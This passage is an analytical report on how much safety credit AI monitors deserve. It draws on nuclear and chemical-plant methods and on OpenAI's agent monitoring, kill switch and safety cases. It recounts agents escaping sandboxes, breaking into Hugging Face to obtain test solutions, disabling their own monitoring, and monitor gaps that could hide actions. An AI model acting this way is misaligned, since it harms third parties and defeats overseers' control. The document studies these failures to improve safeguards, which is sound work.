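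The main difficulty is finding a guard that works without AI. A self-driving car's guard has to detect where the other vehicles are, and Bloomfield and Rushby think this is hard without machine learning. Winther and Fredriksen are more optimistic. In their simplified example, LiDAR or radar with basic rules prevents collisions, and a cable buried in the road keeps the car in its lane. Programming a car to follow the cable would be easy, but it would be very expensive to install one on every road.

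Simple guards work well for hazards that can be detected by measuring a quantity such as pressure. Judging whether an AI agent's code is malicious requires understanding the code, so the monitor will probably be another AI model. A fixed permission rule can still stop the agent from deleting backups, whatever the agent's intention.

Bloomfield and Rushby's argument against relying on tests is strongest for very demanding claims, such as less than one failure in a billion demands. A credit of 10, which means a PFD of 0.1, is a much smaller claim. To support it, a monitor must handle 29 emergencies without a miss, compared with about 300 for a PFD of 0.01 and about 3,000 for 0.001. A developer might collect 29 suitable events for a common kind of equipment fault, but hardly for a rare nuclear accident. The limits of testing are therefore a good reason to refuse high credit, but a weaker reason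 to refuse all credit.

### The three regulators' principles

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC state that no method currently exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. An analyst therefore has no probability of failure on demand (PFD) to enter for an AI monitor. The regulators suggest that confidence may have to come from the architecture around the AI, and that in many applications putting the simplest possible technology beside it may be an effective way to keep unknown failures from causing harm.

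Taken literally, their statement is too strong, since 29 successful demands do support a number. But that number applies only to events like those in the test and to the model as it was then. The regulators warn that performance in a laboratory may not carry over to a plant, and that a model that keeps adapting can soon make its earlier tests obsolete. They also warn against moving a model to a new job without fresh evidence. For example, a camera system that detects fires in an auxiliary building may perform differently in a room full of safety equipment.

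They ask for more caution in some uses than in others. If an AI takes over hazardous work in a glove box, a sealed chamber for handling radioactive material, the lower radiation dose to workers may far outweigh the risk that the machine damages the box. They think AI would be very hard to justify at present where failure would be very serious and no conventional equipment could prevent the consequences. These are principles, not requirements, and each regulator will still make its own decisions.

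### How ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies AI

ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reprinted, labels the different uses of AI with letters. The examples in the right-hand column apply this scheme to a plant.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, can make automatic decisions | A network that shuts the plant down |
| A2 | In the safety system, cannot make automatic decisions | A network that looks for faults in the shutdown sensors |
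| B1 and B2 | Used only while engineers develop the safety system | A network that helps to choose shutdown settings |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | An early-warning monitor that leads operators to act before a shutdown |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A network on an isolated computer that writes efficiency reports |

The scheme also classifies AI by how far available methods can check it, from Class I, where existing standards are enough, to Class III, where no adequate methods are known.

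An uncredited monitor normally belongs in Level C, which expressly includes AI that further reduces risk but whose failure would not make the risk unacceptable. Even without credit, a Class III model remains a problem because the report identifies no adequate set of methods for it at any level from A1 to C. Existing methods suffice for every class only at Level D, where separation prevents the AI from affecting the safety function. An owner who wants operators to act on the monitor's warnings cannot easily claim Level D.

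The classification also assumes that models at Levels A to C stop learning before they enter service. Winther and Fredriksen, by contrast, would let an AI controller keep learning in a plant with an independent shutdown system. Such a controller can change how often the shutdown system has to act, which the report gives as an example of Level C, so a plant owner would have to justify the learning separately.

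TR 5469 sets no requirements, but its planned successor, TS 22440, would. TS 22440 began as a single document and now has three parts. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project page, describes Part 1 as requirements, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, a proposal for new work, describes Part 2 as guidance. Part 3 will give examples. In May 2026, the Serbian standards institute listed Part 3 as a committee draft whose comment period had closed on 11 April. The British Standards Institution still listed TR 5469 as current in August 2026. An owner who needs a rule for AI credit today has to take it from older standards written for other equipment.

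### Layer-of-protection analysis

Chemical plants and refineries usually use layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) to decide how much credit each safeguard gets. Companies developed it in the 1990s, partly because some early standards would have required a high-integrity safety system even where other safeguards had already reduced the risk enough. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues After 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, think engineers have probably done several million of these analyses. Bridges and Dowell were principal authors of the first textbook on the method.

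The analyst chooses one cause and one consequence, such as a failed cooling pump and a burst vessel, and estimates how often the cause occurs. Each protection layer then reduces that rate:

accident rate = rate of the cause × PFD of layer 1 × PFD of layer 2 × …

The analyst compares the result with the rate the company tolerates. The inputs are rough, so the result is accurate only to within about a factor of ten.

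Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. A layer also has to meet several other conditions before it earns credit, and an AI monitor can run into trouble with each:

- It must address the specific hazard. A monitor that reports only that the plant looks unusual may not tell the crew what to do.
- It must not depend on the failed equipment or on another credited layer. A monitor that reads the same broken sensor as the control system may be blind to the fault.
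- Its owner must test it, keep records and allow audits.
- It must be secure against tampering.
- Someone must review every change, including a retrained model.

The independence rule applies to people too. Bridges and colleagues say an analyst may not count the same work group twice in one scenario. If the analysis already credits the control-room crew for responding to a high-temperature alarm, an AI monitor that alerts the same crew adds no credit, however accurate it is.

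A layer also includes everything that could prevent it from working. For example, a relief valve opens to release excess pressure, but it can't do this if workers have left an isolation valve closed after maintenance. In several company studies, the relief valve itself failed in 0.1 to 2 per cent of demands. Workers had left an isolation valve closed in 1 to 4 per cent of cases, even where a tag said it was sealed open. The industry's guideline committee therefore set the PFD of the whole arrangement at 0.1 until the site proves through an independent audit that the error rate is below 0.5 per cent or installs a more reliable way to keep the path open.

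Even an accurate AI monitor gives no protection while it is out of action. Suppose its model misses one event in 100, and updates, muted alarms or a broken data feed leave it out of action 5 per cent of the time. It then succeeds in 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94 per cent, of demands. Its probability of failure on demand is about 0.06, so its risk reduction factor is about 17, compared with 100 if it were always available.

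Conventional layers also often lack evidence to justify the safety credit they receive. Bridges and colleagues find that many analysts take numbers from a handbook without checking that they hold at their own site. They judge that a plant should report 20 to 100 near misses for every loss, but the industry reports about two. Most of the companies they deal with have no programme for testing how people respond to critical alarms. A sceptic who denies an AI monitor credit because evidence is lacking should apply the same test to the human operator.

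### The cap of ten for ordinary control systems

Under IEC 61511, the version of IEC 61508 for the process industries, an analyst may claim a risk reduction factor of no more than 10 for a protection layer in an ordinary control system that does not follow the safety standard. The equipment still has to achieve the claimed reduction. Ed Marszal, who helps to develop the standard and is president of the process-safety consultancy Kenexis, explains the rule in a Kenexis podcast.

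The limit is consistent with safety integrity levels (SILs), since SIL 1 begins just above a risk reduction factor of 10. An owner who claims more than the limit is claiming SIL performance and needs the evidence to support that claim.

Marszal's example is a fired heater, in which a liquid flows through tubes inside a furnace. If the flow stops, the tubes can overheat and burst. A safety system can cut off the fuel, but restarting the heater takes a long time and costs money. Many owners therefore delay the safety system slightly, where the tubes can tolerate it, and program the control system to turn the flame down first. If the flow returns, the heater doesn't have to shut down. Turning the flame down reduces the risk, so the owner may claim credit for reducing it by up to a factor of 10.

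The independence rules can reduce that credit to zero. In the heater, a faulty control loop may have caused the loss of flow. The same control system may also turn down the flame and display the alarm that the operator responds to. The standard lets an ordinary control system fill at most two of these roles in one scenario, so if it caused the loss of flow, the analyst can credit either the smaller flame or the alarm, but not both. Marszal also denies that a hot standby, a spare controller ready to take over, makes the control system redundant.

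An AI monitor on an ordinary computer resembles an ordinary control system more than a certified safety system. A cautious analyst would therefore apply IEC 61511's cap, although it was not written for AI, and credit the monitor with a risk reduction factor of at most 10. If the monitor takes its data from the control system and shows its alarms on the same screens, it may also count, along with existing layers, toward the standard's limit of two control-system layers.

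### One plant with three amounts of credit

Suppose a dangerous event occurs once every 10 years and the company tolerates 2 × 10⁻⁵ accidents a year, or one in 50,000 years. The required risk reduction is:

0.1 ÷ (2 × 10⁻⁵) = 5,000

Any safety credit given to the AI monitor reduces how much protection the other layers must provide. The last column shows the accident rate if the owner buys exactly that reduced amount and the monitor turns out to be useless.

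| Credit for the monitor | Factor left to find | PFD required | SIL of the other protection | Accident rate with a useless monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 0.0002 | 3 | 1 in 50,000 years |
| 10, the cap | 500 | 0.002 | 2 | 1 in 5,000 years |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 | 1 | 1 in 500 years |

A SIL 3 function usually needs duplicated sensors and valves and more frequent testing, while a SIL 1 function can often be a single chain. The difference in cost can be large, so the owner has a strong incentive to claim the factor of 100.

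If the owner claims that the monitor reduces accidents by a factor of 100 and it reduces them only by a factor of 10, accidents happen ten times more often than the company tolerates. If the owner claims no credit for the monitor, the plant meets its target without it, and the same tenfold reduction lowers the rate to one accident in 500,000 years.

A shared component causes a less visible error. Suppose the owner claims risk reduction factors of 100 for the monitor and 50 for the shutdown function, but both depend on a sensor that fails in one demand out of 1,000. An analyst who multiplies the two PFDs gets 0.0002. Adding the sensor gives about 0.0012, so the accident rate is six times the target. If the monitor got no credit, the sensor would be included in the calculation for the SIL 3 function. Its PFD of 0.001 would exceed the 0.0002 allowed for the whole function, so the analyst would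 have to notice the problem.

A company that thinks a SIL 3 function is too expensive can avoid buying one without crediting the AI layer with a risk reduction factor of 100. It can add a different layer, such as a relief valve, or change the process so that the dangerous event happens less often. It can also gather evidence that the AI layer reduces risk by a factor of 10 and buy a SIL 2 function.

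### How portable pumps and generators earn partial credit

American nuclear plants have faced a similar choice with equipment not built to nuclear standards. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the emergency generators at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors lost cooling and melted down. A year later the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for a long loss of power. The plants bought portable pumps, generators, hoses and cables under a programme called FLEX. Most of this equipment is commercial. The plants keep spares and store the equipment where floods and earthquakes should not destroy it.

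Owners then wanted their risk assessments to count this portable equipment in other accidents too. In 2016 the Nuclear Energy Institute proposed three levels of detail for doing so: a qualitative judgement, a simplified calculation, or a full probabilistic model. In 2017 NRC staff accepted the general idea but objected to some of the numbers. Analysts had little failure data for portable machines, so they had used the rates for permanently installed ones, sometimes with a multiplier for caution. The staff wanted a justification for each rate. They also found that existing methods for estimating human error did not properly cover tasks such as towing a pump into place and laying hoses.

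The industry responded by collecting test and failure records from the plants. The portable machines were generally less reliable than the installed ones, and risk models could now use failure rates drawn from the portable machines' own records. The NRC asked a panel of experts to estimate the chances of error in the human tasks.

An example with invented rates shows how the parts combine. Suppose a portable generator fails to start in 2 per cent of attempts and, once running, fails at a rate of 0.2 per cent per hour. It has to run for 24 hours, and the crew fails to deploy it in time in 5 per cent of emergencies. The chance of success is:

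0.98 × exp(−0.002 × 24) × 0.95 ≈ 0.89

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is about 0.11, which gives a risk reduction factor of 9. A perfect generator would raise the factor only to 20, because the crew's errors would remain. A risk assessment with these rates could give the equipment modest but useful credit, even though nobody had qualified it as safety-grade.

Generators are a good precedent for partial credit, but a test run shows whether a generator can do most of what an accident would require, while a test of an AI monitor shows much less unless the test events resemble the emergency. The monitor's owner would therefore find it harder to collect failure rates that deserve the same confidence.

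### The OECD agency's exercise on plant monitoring

The closest thing to a regulatory trial of an AI plant monitor has been a discussion exercise. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* summarises the first round, in which regulators, plant operators and technology developers considered a hypothetical AI that checks live plant data for anomalies. About 30 people attended the round's workshop in Toronto in October 2025, according to the agency's *AI in nuclear operations*.

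The participants worked from a mock safety and security case. They saw potential benefits in such a monitor, including earlier fault detection, larger safety margins and lower costs. But they agreed that an AI's ability to explain its output would not be enough where the safety consequences are high. For those uses they wanted to keep defence in depth, meaning several different barriers.

Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that one possible use of the monitor was to justify running the plant closer to its operating limits. In response, participants insisted on diverse and redundant barriers. Fixed rules or a physics model could check the AI's output, or the AI could provide a second analysis alongside conventional methods.

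An owner who runs a plant closer to its limits because they expect the monitor to detect trouble sooner is giving the monitor a form of credit, even if the safety case assigns it no probability of failure on demand (PFD). If the monitor then fails, the plant has less margin, and so less time to respond, than it had before the monitor was installed.

The exercise did not test a working monitor or set an amount of credit. Its participants recommended working groups on validation, practical limits for AI, and using defence in depth to manage the remaining risk. The agency has since held another workshop in Korea, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *AI and nuclear safety in focus during RegLab Deep Dive Workshop* (2026) says a public report will follow.

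### Operators may depend on the monitor anyway

Critics of the no-credit rule doubt that people will behave as the safety analysis assumes. If a monitor has been right for two years, the crew may stop looking for the faults it usually finds. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn that people who trust an AI completely may stop checking it and no longer serve as an effective backup. Participants in the OECD exercise also worried that workers would lose skills.

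Suppose the plant in the worked case gets its risk reduction factor of 5,000 from a SIL 2 shutdown function with a factor of 500 and an attentive crew with a factor of 10. The AI monitor gets no credit. Before it was installed, the crew missed one event in ten. Now they act on every alarm it raises, but they miss half of the events for which it raises none.

If the monitor misses 5 per cent of events, the crew and monitor together miss 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5 per cent, a quarter of the share missed before. But if the monitor's training data doesn't include a slow leak, it never raises an alarm for one, and the crew misses half of these leaks. If such a leak occurs once in 10 years, the accident rate is 0.1 × 0.5 ÷ 500, or 10⁻⁴ a year. This is five times the target, even though the analyst gave the monitor no credit. The analyst gave the crew too much credit, because that figure was calculated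 before the monitor changed how they work.

A monitor can also receive credit indirectly, through plant records. Suppose it helps operators correct problems early, so that the shutdown system has to act once in 50 years instead of once in 10. An analyst who updates the demand rate from those records will reduce the required risk reduction from 5,000 to 1,000. This gives the monitor credit for a factor of five without anyone having examined it. If the owner then installs a cheaper shutdown function, the plant's safety depends on the monitor.

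The objection means that an owner who gives the monitor no credit must also prevent or measure dependence on it, but it does not show that the monitor deserves more. The three regulators suggest training, conventional software as a guardrail, and alarms for when the AI's performance is doubtful. The owner can also run drills with the monitor switched off or silent when it should raise an alarm, and use the crew's failure rate in them as its PFD. For demand rates, the analyst can keep the figure from before the monitor was installed or count the events the monitor helped to stop as demands.

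Few companies test their crews' response to alarms, so drills of this kind would be new to many plants. If the crew can no longer find a leak without the monitor, the monitor has become part of the safety function under HSE's rule, regardless of how the analysis classifies it. The owner then has to restore the crew's skill, add another layer, or find the evidence to justify giving the monitor credit.

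## How AI developers rely on monitors in ordinary data centres

Companies that run AI agents have to depend on monitors more than most plant owners do. A reactor has a trip button and a chemical plant has relief valves, but no simple gauge can show that an agent is about to break into another company's servers. The companies measure how well their monitors work, combine them with other safeguards, and change them after failures, rather than qualifying them in advance.

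OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that because no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, a developer also needs close monitoring, safeguards that can intervene, and a way to pause or withdraw the model.

OpenAI's example is a model built to work alone for long periods. It often kept trying when its sandbox, the isolated environment it ran in, blocked it, whereas earlier models usually gave up. Once, when told to post its results only on the company's Slack, it spent an hour finding a way out of the sandbox and posted them on a public website. In another case, each step looked acceptable, but together they led to something nobody would have approved. The existing tests had captured none of this behaviour. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions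 and can halt the session.

When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be low-severity. The post gives no counts, so nobody outside the company can calculate a probability of failure on demand (PFD) from this result.

The threat also changes quickly. In August 2026 OpenAI said that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the "critical" level of its risk framework. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, a model at that level can find and exploit serious flaws in hardened systems on its own, and much of the framework dates from 2023, when such risks were theoretical. If qualifying a monitor took two years, it would have been tested on far weaker agents than the ones it then had to watch.

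This is a good argument against relying on a fixed test of the monitor's judgement, but a weaker one against qualifying the stop mechanism, because withdrawing an agent's permissions is the same task whatever the agent is trying to do.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic monitor

Before July 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal coding agents and on its main reinforcement learning runs, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, extended the monitoring requirement to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and to all tool use by Astra.

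By late October, the system covered every training run and evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra, as well as all internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. It covered "most workloads" for models above the level of GPT-5.5 Thinking, an older model. The August requirement and the October description of coverage used different thresholds, so it is unclear whether every run that the August rule named had a monitor by October.

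The system works in stages, which Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) describes:

1. Small classifiers called activation probes look for worrying patterns in the numbers inside the model as it generates text.
2. A language model reviews the agent's recent conversation, its written reasoning and its use of tools.
3. An investigating agent reads the full history and can run code in isolation to check what happened.
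4. For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the history with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

OpenAI also sends the second stage a random 5 per cent of the traffic that the probes do not flag. If the probes miss some kind of misbehaviour, the sample has a 5 per cent chance of including any single instance. Over 100 instances, the chance of including at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. The sample is therefore useful for discovering misbehaviour that the probes repeatedly miss, but it is unlikely to stop a single dangerous act. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the main training runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer.

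A case reaches a person only if each of these stages passes it on, so adding stages does not add protection as adding layers does in a chemical plant. If each of three stages passes on 95 per cent of the real cases it receives, about 86 per cent (0.95³) reach a person. The later stages reduce the number of false alarms staff have to review, but they cannot recover a real case that an earlier stage dismissed. The sandbox and the model's own training are closer to separate protection layers, provided they fail independently.

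Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses a similar sequence for another purpose, detecting people who seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of january 2026* (2026), a research round-up, describes the system as probes backed by a language model and reports that it did well when testers tried to get past it. According to the round-up, however, this work addresses misuse by people and leaves open whether a model could learn during training to evade the probes. The good result against human users is therefore little evidence of how well the system would work against AI agents.

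### Targets and results

OpenAI's statements mix goals, estimates and measurements, and three of the figures happen to be 30 minutes.

| Figure | What it refers to | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | Computing spent on monitoring, relative to the model use it monitors | Estimate, August |
| 30 minutes | Time from the system surfacing a concern to an alert | Target |
| 30 minutes | Time staff have to rule out a false alarm before they should pause the activity | Rule for staff |
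| 30 minutes | Longest gap between checks on the main training runs and internal Codex traffic | Target, not yet met in October |
| 15 minutes, then 3 | Time to flag a real breach in September, then for a person to begin reviewing it | Result, one event |
| About 30 minutes | Time from first escape to alert in a replay of the July incident | Result, company's own simulation |
| 35 seconds | Longest delay between a stop instruction and the end of model output | Company's stated maximum |

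If OpenAI met every target but used all the time allowed, an agent could act for about an hour and a half: 30 minutes until the next check, 30 until the alert, 30 for the staff to decide, and 35 seconds to stop. At one action every ten seconds, it could take about 540 actions, or about 110 with the September times and an immediate decision to stop. A monitor this slow can limit the damage from a long attack, but only the sandbox or a permission rule can prevent an act that does its harm in the first minute.

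The 20 per cent overhead is a share of only the model use that OpenAI monitors. If a company monitored half of its use, the overhead would be 10 per cent of the total, but OpenAI does not say what share it monitors. The overhead also varies a lot between kinds of work. Even so, the figure shows that running a redundant second copy would add substantial overhead here.

### A central switch that fails closed

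OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service, announced in November 2026, that tracks research jobs and can stop them. The stop mechanism is easier to judge than the monitors because its task is narrow.

Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how stopping a job works. Each job has an identification number, which it sends to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, whenever it needs output. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue, and rejects the request if a monitor or a researcher has stopped the job. The delay can be up to 35 seconds because the engines store recent permissions for a short time, so that Control Room does not have to handle every request.

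If Control Room fails, the engines reject all requests, which puts the agents in their safe state. By mid-November the arrangement applied to research on the most advanced models, and OpenAI expected to extend it to other work within days, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

OpenAI put the switch in the inference engines because research code is scattered and changes often, which makes it a bad place for critical protection. Safety engineers similarly confine trust to a small component that rarely changes. Control Room would therefore be a better candidate for formal qualification than any of the monitors. Its remaining weakness is that it stops only the model. The rest of the job can keep running, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, so a program the agent has already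 started might continue without it. CIOL also reports that OpenAI has published no independent performance results, and no figures on how often it has used the switch or how many stops were false alarms.

### The July 2026 incident

The best evidence on how AI developers rely on monitors in ordinary data centres comes from a failure at OpenAI. In July 2026, agents in an internal test of hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to try to obtain solutions to the test's tasks. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards during the test so it could measure what the models could do. It described the events in a technical report in August.

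Part of the barrier was an ordinary commercial product, JFrog's package service Artifactory. OpenAI used it to supply the software packages the agents needed for their work, so that the agents would not have to contact the internet. Artifactory had previously unknown flaws, and it became the agents' main way past the barrier.

OpenAI had monitors that read a model's actions and written reasoning, but did not apply them to this test. Its ordinary security tools did raise an alarm, and the dates show how little that achieved:

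| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | An internal team notices an agent using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool reports suspicious network activity, and responders trace it to the hacking test, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of the package service, and take it offline |
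| 7 July | Hacking tests resume with some fixes in place |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again through a different flaw |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious internal activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI links it to the Hugging Face breach and begins containment |

OpenAI discovered the problem 11 days after the agents got out and 22 days after the June alert. Hugging Face had already disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible.

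OpenAI later replayed the recorded behaviour with its expanded monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. The existing technique, properly applied, would therefore plausibly have given enough warning. But OpenAI was testing its own improved monitors on the event that prompted the improvement, and Diario TI reports no published independent validation. Even if the trial were unbiased, a single success would show only that the miss rate is below 95 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

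The breach in September is better evidence because it was live. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated, and the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes. OpenAI paused its main reinforcement learning runs and resumed them on 1 October. But the breach can't be used to calculate a miss rate either, because the monitors themselves detected it, and a breach they missed might still be unknown.

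#### What qualification would have caught

OpenAI's report does not list a faulty processor, an overheated server or a corrupted calculation as a cause. Testing the computers for heat and vibration or certifying their chips would have made no difference.

The flaws in the package service are a harder case for the nuclear industry's method for commercial products. A buyer following that method would first have asked what the service had to do for safety, which was to supply packages without giving agents a route to the internet. Asking this might have led OpenAI to restrict the service or put a second barrier behind it. Functional tests would probably have missed the flaws, which the maker hadn't known about either. After OpenAI responded to one set of weaknesses, the agents took only a day to find another way through.

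A safety analysis of the whole test would have exposed the failure to apply the monitors. Under HSE's rule that every element a safety function needs is part of it, an analyst would have had to name the component that detects an escape. A certified monitor that nobody connects to the test has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 1. Incomplete coverage also limits the risk reduction that can be credited to monitors elsewhere. If monitors cover 90 per cent of the work and dangerous acts are spread evenly across it, the risk reduction factor cannot exceed 10, however accurate the monitors are. In July the gap was worse than average coverage would suggest, because the unmonitored test was designed to provoke hacking.

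The response to the June alert was a human failure. In a plant with a qualified shutdown function, the conditions for stopping are set in advance, and the on-call engineer usually cannot choose whether to continue. OpenAI has since moved towards this with a rule that staff should pause an activity if they cannot clear the alert within 30 minutes, which puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to continue. If the rule had applied on 27 June, the responders would probably have stopped the test, because they had already confirmed that the activity was real.

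Regular drills would have revealed the slow detection. For example, if OpenAI had staged a harmless escape in June and nobody had noticed for a week, it would have known that its safety function did not work. The incident therefore supports analysing and testing the complete safety function, but hardly supports the narrower demand for qualified hardware.

### Whether agents can reach their own monitor

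A monitor in a data centre is at risk in a way that a plant monitor rarely is, because the AI it watches can write code and may have access to the same systems. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents doing routine coding work weakened OpenAI's monitoring in two incidents in October.

METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofit groups that study AI risks, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the researchers it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

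The two outside reviewers examined the system as it stood on or before 21 July, so their findings do not describe the expanded version. They published only a summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive details. Still, in three weeks they found problems that OpenAI's staff had not fixed, which is a strong argument for outside review and a reason to doubt a miss rate measured only by the developer.

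#### NVIDIA's separate watchdog

One answer is to run the monitor on separate hardware from the agent. NVIDIA (2026) published such a design, the Open Agent Safety Platform, in September. The agent runs on a server's main processor inside OpenShell, an open-source program that confines it to a sandbox and applies rules about what it may do. The monitor, Sentry, runs on BlueField-4, a network processor in the same machine.

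In NVIDIA's Vera Rubin systems, BlueField-4 sits on the machine's only path to the AI model. An agent consists of a program that carries out actions and a model that chooses them, and the model usually runs elsewhere. Each time the program needs a decision, its request must pass through BlueField-4. Sentry can compare these requests with the agent's tool use and with the rules, and block them in real time.

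Suppose an agent that attacks its server gains full control once in 100 attempts. Any monitor that relies on that server's operating system then fails in at least 1 per cent of attacks, even if it would otherwise detect every one. A watchdog on another processor does not fail for that reason, and it can cut the agent off from its model without relying on the server, much as a safety island can stop a machine whose main processor has failed.

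The design still works only if agents have no path to a model except through BlueField-4. In July, OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access but reached the internet through a service meant for another purpose. After every change to the network, a buyer would have to show that no other service can carry an agent's requests to a model. As with Control Room, programs already running on the server may continue after the path is cut.

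The watchdog is also a commercial processor running complex software. A flaw in it could let an agent get past it, and one faulty update could disable every copy at once. Running the program on a separate processor also does not make its judgements more accurate.

NVIDIA makes both processors, and this account of the product is its own. No published assessment yet shows how often Sentry misses a dangerous action, how often it blocks a harmless one, or how well BlueField-4 resists an agent that attacks it. Until one does, an analyst could count the separation as removing one common cause of failure, but would have no probability of failure on demand (PFD) for the watchdog.

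### Safety cases and their critics

In a safety case, the people responsible for a system set out step by step why its risks are acceptable for a particular use, and back each step with evidence. British nuclear engineers formally introduced the method in 1965, and several other industries later adopted it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed using it for the most capable AI models, arguing that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

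A developer could use such an argument to justify relying on a monitor to a defined extent. The developer would have to state what the monitor must detect, which agents it covers, what happens when it fails, and what evidence supports each claim.

OpenAI took up the idea on 28 September 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and that these should ideally rise to the level of safety cases. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out the contents under three headings:

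- Alignment training should avoid rewarding models for cheating. Developers should clean the training tasks, penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, and track whether models recognise that they are being tested.
- Containment should include attacks by the developer's own models on the sandbox and on every service that a model could touch during training.
- Monitoring should catch as many misaligned actions as possible, alert a person and pause the run automatically before it causes harm. Developers should also keep records that agents cannot alter.

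The advice on containment would have applied directly to the package service in July. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out the stage when agents receive real permissions inside a company or at its customers.

OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard. Six weeks later, it said that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. By comparison, the Achau interlocking took almost seven years. OpenAI's documents may be useful, but the short timescale suggests that OpenAI means something much less demanding by "safety case".

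#### The safety engineers' objection

Safety engineers had already criticised AI researchers for using the term "safety case" without following the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the argument for using safety cases in AI rests on their record in dangerous industries. AI developers cannot appeal to that record if they leave out the techniques those industries use.

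Their main complaint is that in much of the AI literature, the safety case starts when the model is finished, and the argument that it is safe to release is that tests have found nothing seriously wrong. A traditional safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. Engineers identify the hazards, decide how much risk is acceptable, change the design to control the hazards, and update the argument as they learn more.

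Feakins and his colleagues compare this with aircraft engines. An engine maker tests what happens when a bird hits the blades, but that test is one step in the argument that the aircraft is safe. The safety itself comes from engineering decisions made throughout development. For an AI model, the equivalent decisions might include removing dangerous material from the training data, or considering the risks of a new type of model before anyone builds it.

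They also object to safety cases that offer evidence for a claim without an argument connecting the two. A developer might claim that a monitor will stop an escaping agent and attach a report that it caught 98 per cent of test cases. The developer would still need to explain why the test cases resemble real escapes, whether the monitor runs wherever escapes could occur, and what happens in the other 2 per cent. Without that argument, the safety case can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already taken.

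Feakins and his colleagues somewhat overstate the contrast. *Safety cases for frontier AI* explicitly includes decisions about development, and they acknowledge that it briefly discusses the rest of a system's life. Their criticism was also about the research literature, and OpenAI's September guidelines partly address it by starting with training.

#### The developers' best reply

Developers' strongest defence is that they cannot design a model's behaviour as an engineer designs an engine part. New abilities appear during training, and nobody can list all the hazards beforehand. OpenAI cites this "emergent complexity" to explain why nuclear rigour is hard to reach. Much of the available evidence then comes from testing, watching and correcting the model. Since July, OpenAI has extended its monitors, cut its main training runs off from the live internet and built a central switch, all within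 about four months. A plant bound to a long qualification process could hardly have made such extensive changes so quickly.

This reply justifies learning from operation, but it does not answer the complaint about method. A safety case that engineers keep up to date also lets them learn from operation, and it would have given them a place to record the warnings from May and June. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. An unforeseeable new ability was only part of the problem in July, because people had seen agents misuse the service weeks before.

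Learning from failures also depends on people being able to survive them and repair the damage. Hugging Face, for example, could replace its stolen credentials. But if a monitor's first serious failure could kill people, improving the monitor afterwards would be too late, so the developer would need evidence beforehand that it works.

AI developers can easily stage emergencies to test their monitors, whereas nuclear operators can't stage a real accident. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet and cross other security boundaries. A developer might run the 300 or so attempts needed to support a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01 in a few days, but would have to repeat them for each new model that might attack differently.

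## How commercial chips behave in normal service and in extreme conditions

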